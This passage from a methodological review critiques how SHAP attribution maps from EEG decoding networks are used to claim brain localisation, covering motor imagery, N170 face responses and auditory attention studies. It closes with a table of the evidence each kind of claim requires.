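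Vishnupriya and colleagues also looked for one set of channels that would work for everyone. They took the 21 channels that more than 20 of the 54 networks had selected, and reached 84.37 percent. Each person's data had helped train 53 of those networks, so this set was not chosen independently of the people it was tested on.

They note that the method selected channels from the frontal and visual areas, and say that these areas are also involved in motor imagery. The accuracy figures don't support the second claim, because participants followed a visual cue and the extra channels may have improved accuracy by picking up eye movements or the brain's response to the cue.

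### Frontal electrodes and imagined hands

Pérez-Velasco, Marcos-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling motor imagery brain patterns using explainable artificial intelligence*, set out to learn about the brain from SHAP values. Their network, EEGSym, distinguished imagined movements of the left and right hand from three seconds of EEG at 16 electrodes. The recordings came from 109 people who received no feedback and 62 who saw feedback on a screen from two seconds after the cue. On people it had not been trained on, the network was 88.6 percent accurate in the first group and 90.2 percent in the second, so it was clearly not just recognising trials or individuals.

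They used GradientExplainer with an all-zero recording as the only reference, because EEG averages to zero and they reasoned that zero would therefore approximate SHAP values better than any finite background set. That reasoning holds for a linear model but not for a nonlinear network, as explained earlier.

The frontal electrodes F7 and F8 received 34.3 percent of the total absolute attribution, and C3 and C4, over the motor cortex, received 18.1 percent. The attribution peaked 200 to 400 milliseconds after the cue. Pérez-Velasco and colleagues conclude that motor imagery involves a broad network that includes the prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. They also describe these regions becoming active in an order similar to that in real movement.

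Eye movements could produce much of the same map. In the recordings without feedback, a target appeared on the left or right of the screen to show which hand to imagine. People typically begin to look at a new target after about 200 milliseconds, and F7 and F8 are near the outer corners of the eyes, so they pick up sideways glances. The listed processing steps don't include removing eye signals. In the group with feedback, a second peak appeared 200 to 400 milliseconds after the feedback started, when people might also move their eyes. Eye movements were also suspected in a similar task in the LaBraM study described earlier. The earlier attribution at the back of the head, 100 to 300 milliseconds after the cue, could instead be a visual response to a target on one side.

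Pérez-Velasco and colleagues support the proposal in two ways. First, they cite earlier research on real movement, much of it with electrodes inside the skull, which found activity in the same regions. This makes the proposal plausible but can't show where the signal at F7 came from. Second, they tested a set of eight electrodes chosen by SHAP values. In the group without feedback, it reached 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 84.5 percent for the eight electrodes they had used before. With feedback, the difference was only 0.3 points and not significant. The new set replaced F3, F4, Cz and Pz with F7, F8, T7 and T8, so the improvement could come from either added pair, and an eye signal at F7 and F8 would also improve accuracy.

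The older set leaves out F7, F8 and six other electrodes that together received more than half of the attribution. Yet its accuracy was only 4.1 points lower than the full set's without feedback, and 1.8 points lower with feedback. The network's reliance on F7 and F8 therefore doesn't mean that the task depends on them.

A decoder that separates left from right responds only to differences between the two, so a region equally active for both hands would be missing from the map. Pérez-Velasco and colleagues therefore recommend including a resting condition.

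### Faces, blurred faces and scrambled faces

*SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* (Sylvester, Sagehorn and colleagues, 2024) used SHAP values to find event-related potentials, the brain's brief electrical responses to events such as the appearance of a picture. Twenty-six people looked at normal, blurred and scrambled faces while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. A convolutional network identified the type of picture with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The test set included both people the network had trained on and new people, so its accuracy for new people alone is unknown.

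Sylvester and colleagues compared the SHAP values with two standard analyses. They hoped to find the N170, a negative voltage about 170 milliseconds after a face appears, which is usually stronger for faces than for objects. The SHAP values peaked close to that time, at about 150 to 160 milliseconds, for all three picture types. A conventional analysis of the N170 found a significant difference between the picture types, and so did a permutation test that looks for clusters of neighbouring electrodes and time points.

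The location fits the N170 less well, because the most important electrodes were at the middle of the back of the head and the N170 is strongest towards the sides. Sylvester and colleagues mention that the difference between faces and other pictures shrinks when researchers include the midline electrodes, which N170 studies usually leave out. All three analyses used the same recordings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

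The paper's main new claim is that the N170 might reflect "negative selection", in which the brain recognises that a picture is not a face. This claim is based on a lower early peak for faces (0.038) than for blurred or scrambled pictures (about 0.056), and on a second peak for faces at 293 milliseconds.

Another explanation is that the classifier's three probabilities always add up to 1, so the SHAP values of any input for the three answers add up to 0. If the signal at 150 milliseconds raises the probability of "blurred" by 5 points and lowers that of "scrambled" by 4, it must lower "face" by 1. If the three curves show the effects on the three probabilities, a low early value for faces may only mean that the early signal is best at separating blurred from scrambled pictures. The conventional analysis is compatible with this, because the N170 was weaker for blurred faces than for the other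 two types and almost the same for normal and scrambled faces. Blurring removes fine detail, and the visual cortex could respond to that loss without any decision about faces.

The two peaks for faces, 0.0381 and 0.0388, are also too similar to rank without knowing how much they vary between people and training runs. Sylvester and colleagues suggest that a peak twice as high indicates a component twice as important to the neural mechanism, but another network with the same accuracy could rely on the components in different proportions.

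### Evidence for a localisation claim

The claims about the prefrontal cortex and the N170 may be right, but testing them requires several further analyses, each of which can rule out a different alternative explanation.

#### Accurate prediction in new people

The test proposed for the quiz study rules out recognition of trials and individuals by measuring accuracy in new people and comparing it with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The new people's data must also play no part in the channel ranking. Alavi and Williamson add a check for decoders that compare EEG with speech. They shift the EEG by at least two seconds relative to the sound, which keeps the trial recognisable but means the brain's response no longer lines up with the sound. Their decoder then performs at chance, as it should.

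Testing on new people does not rule out signals that work the same way in everyone, such as those from eye movements.

#### Retraining without the channels

Masking a channel replaces its signal in the test recordings without changing the network. The resulting drop in accuracy measures how much that network relies on the channel, but it also includes any errors caused by the unnatural input. Retraining without the channel lets a new network adapt to its absence, so the drop measures how much accuracy depends on information that the remaining channels can't supply.

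In the earlier two-channel example with correlated noise, masking the noise-only channel lowered accuracy by 16 points, while retraining without it lowered accuracy by only 10. If two channels are identical, masking one can greatly reduce accuracy, even though a decoder retrained without it would be just as accurate.

If accuracy falls after retraining without a channel, the remaining channels therefore did not contain an equally good substitute. The channel could still be a suppressor, because losing one also lowers accuracy. To check, the researcher can train a decoder on that channel alone, which would perform at chance if the channel is a suppressor. This check is less conclusive for a group of channels, which can contain both a useful signal and its noise reference. Removing random sets of the same size shows how much accuracy falls just because fewer channels remain.

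#### Decoding from artifact channels alone

If a decoder that receives only eye, muscle or heart signals can predict the target, that artifact could explain the map. Rotaru, Geirnaert and colleagues tested this in *EEG-based decoding of the spatial focus of auditory attention* with 16 people who listened to one of two speakers. In one condition, a video of the speaker appeared on the side they were listening to. In the others, they followed a moving video or crosshair, or looked at the centre of a black screen, so their gaze did not indicate which side they were listening to.

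With the video on the attended side, four channels around the eyes were enough to decode attention above chance. The 64 EEG channels did significantly better than the eye channels in three of the four conditions, which suggests that they contained additional information. But 64 electrodes also pick up muscle activity, and may capture the eye signal more completely than four do.

Separating gaze from attention gave a clearer result. In people the decoder had not been trained on, median accuracy was 69.5 percent when gaze matched attention and 50 to 56.9 percent in the other conditions, none of which was significantly above chance. Decoders trained and tested on the same person reached about 64 to 70 percent even when gaze was uninformative, which Rotaru and colleagues took as a sign of brain activity. However, they had split each trial's segments at random, and *What are we really decoding?*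 (2024) warns that such decoders may respond to trial-specific features.

Poor recordings can't easily explain these failures. In *Linear stimulus reconstruction works*, Geirnaert, Rotaru and colleagues (2024) analysed the same dataset with a linear method that reconstructs the loudness of the attended speech over time and compares it with that of each speaker's voice. The method identified the attended speaker in every condition and also worked in new people, so the participants had been paying attention as instructed.

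A decoder that uses an artifact may also use other signals. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 people paid attention to moving objects in videos. Decoding accuracy fell when they kept their eyes still but remained significantly above chance. It was also lower for objects further from the centre of view, so an object's position can affect the result even without eye movements.

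To test the claim about F7 and F8, a researcher could train a decoder on electrodes next to the eyes, then repeat the experiment with the cue at the centre of the screen. If F7 and F8 then lost their high attribution, that attribution probably came from eye movements or a response to the cue's position.

#### Statistics across people

A group map can depend on a few people with large values, and some channel will always rank first. Testing 64 independent channels at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 96 percent of the time. The person should be the unit of analysis, because a thousand windows from one person give little evidence about anyone else.

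A channel's average absolute SHAP value is above zero even if the channel is useless, so it needs a baseline. A researcher could calculate each channel's share of a person's total attribution, then subtract its share in networks trained on shuffled labels. Shares are used instead of raw values because those networks may have smaller SHAP values everywhere.

A permutation test can then correct for the number of channels. The researcher computes a test statistic for every channel, then reverses the signs of the whole map for a random selection of people, recomputes the statistics, and records the largest. After thousands of repetitions, a channel counts as significant if its original statistic exceeds 95 percent of the recorded maxima. Cluster tests are more sensitive to broad effects, but as Sylvester and colleagues note, they don't establish which electrodes or time points are responsible.

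This rules out a pattern that arose by chance because there are many channels, or one driven by a few individuals. The network should not have been trained on data from these people, and preferably the same network should be used for all of them. If each person has a separate network trained on nearly everyone else, the networks share training data, so their maps are not independent.

#### Confirmation from another method

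Even a channel that passes all these tests identifies only a position on the head. Source estimates based on an activation pattern can show whether the voltages fit a source in the proposed region better than one in the eyes or another part of the cortex. These estimates reduce the risk of mistaking the region nearest the channel for the source, but they are affected by errors in the EEG and depend on the head model's assumptions.

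Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, so it can show whether the region responds to the task without relying on how voltages spread. It can't show that the decoder used that response unless the researcher records fMRI and the decoder's input signals at the same time and finds that they vary together from trial to trial. Electrodes inside the skull record much closer to the tissue and largely avoid mixing signals from distant sources, but only certain patients have them, and they cover only part of the brain.

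None of these recordings shows that a region is necessary for the task. Researchers can test this by disturbing the region with magnetic or electrical stimulation and measuring whether performance changes. They can stimulate another site to control for the sensation and muscle twitches. This test would rule out activity that merely accompanies the task, although the disturbance can spread to connected regions.

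### Common claims and the evidence they need

| Sentence in a paper | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model relied most on F7." | A stated explainer and background set, and a larger change in the output when F7 is masked than when other channels are |
| "Networks for this task rely on F7." | The same result across training runs, network designs and groups of people |
| "These 20 channels are sufficient." | A decoder retrained on only those channels and tested on new people, with the ranking based only on training data |
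| "SHAP selects the best channels." | Better accuracy than random, evenly spaced and expected sets of the same size |
| "F7 carries information about the task." | Above-baseline prediction from F7 alone in new people, or a statistical association that holds across people after correction for the number of channels |
| "The decoder uses brain activity." | Accurate prediction when eye, muscle and heart signals cannot reveal the answer |
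| "The prefrontal cortex is active during the task." | A comparison with rest, and a source estimate, fMRI or intracranial recording that places the activity there |
| "The prefrontal cortex contributes more than the motor cortex." | Localised signals from both regions and a direct test of the difference between them across people |
| "The map agrees with known neuroscience." | A prediction made before seeing the map, and a check that likely artifacts would produce a different one |
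| "The prefrontal cortex is necessary for the task." | Worse performance after disturbing that region than after disturbing a control site |
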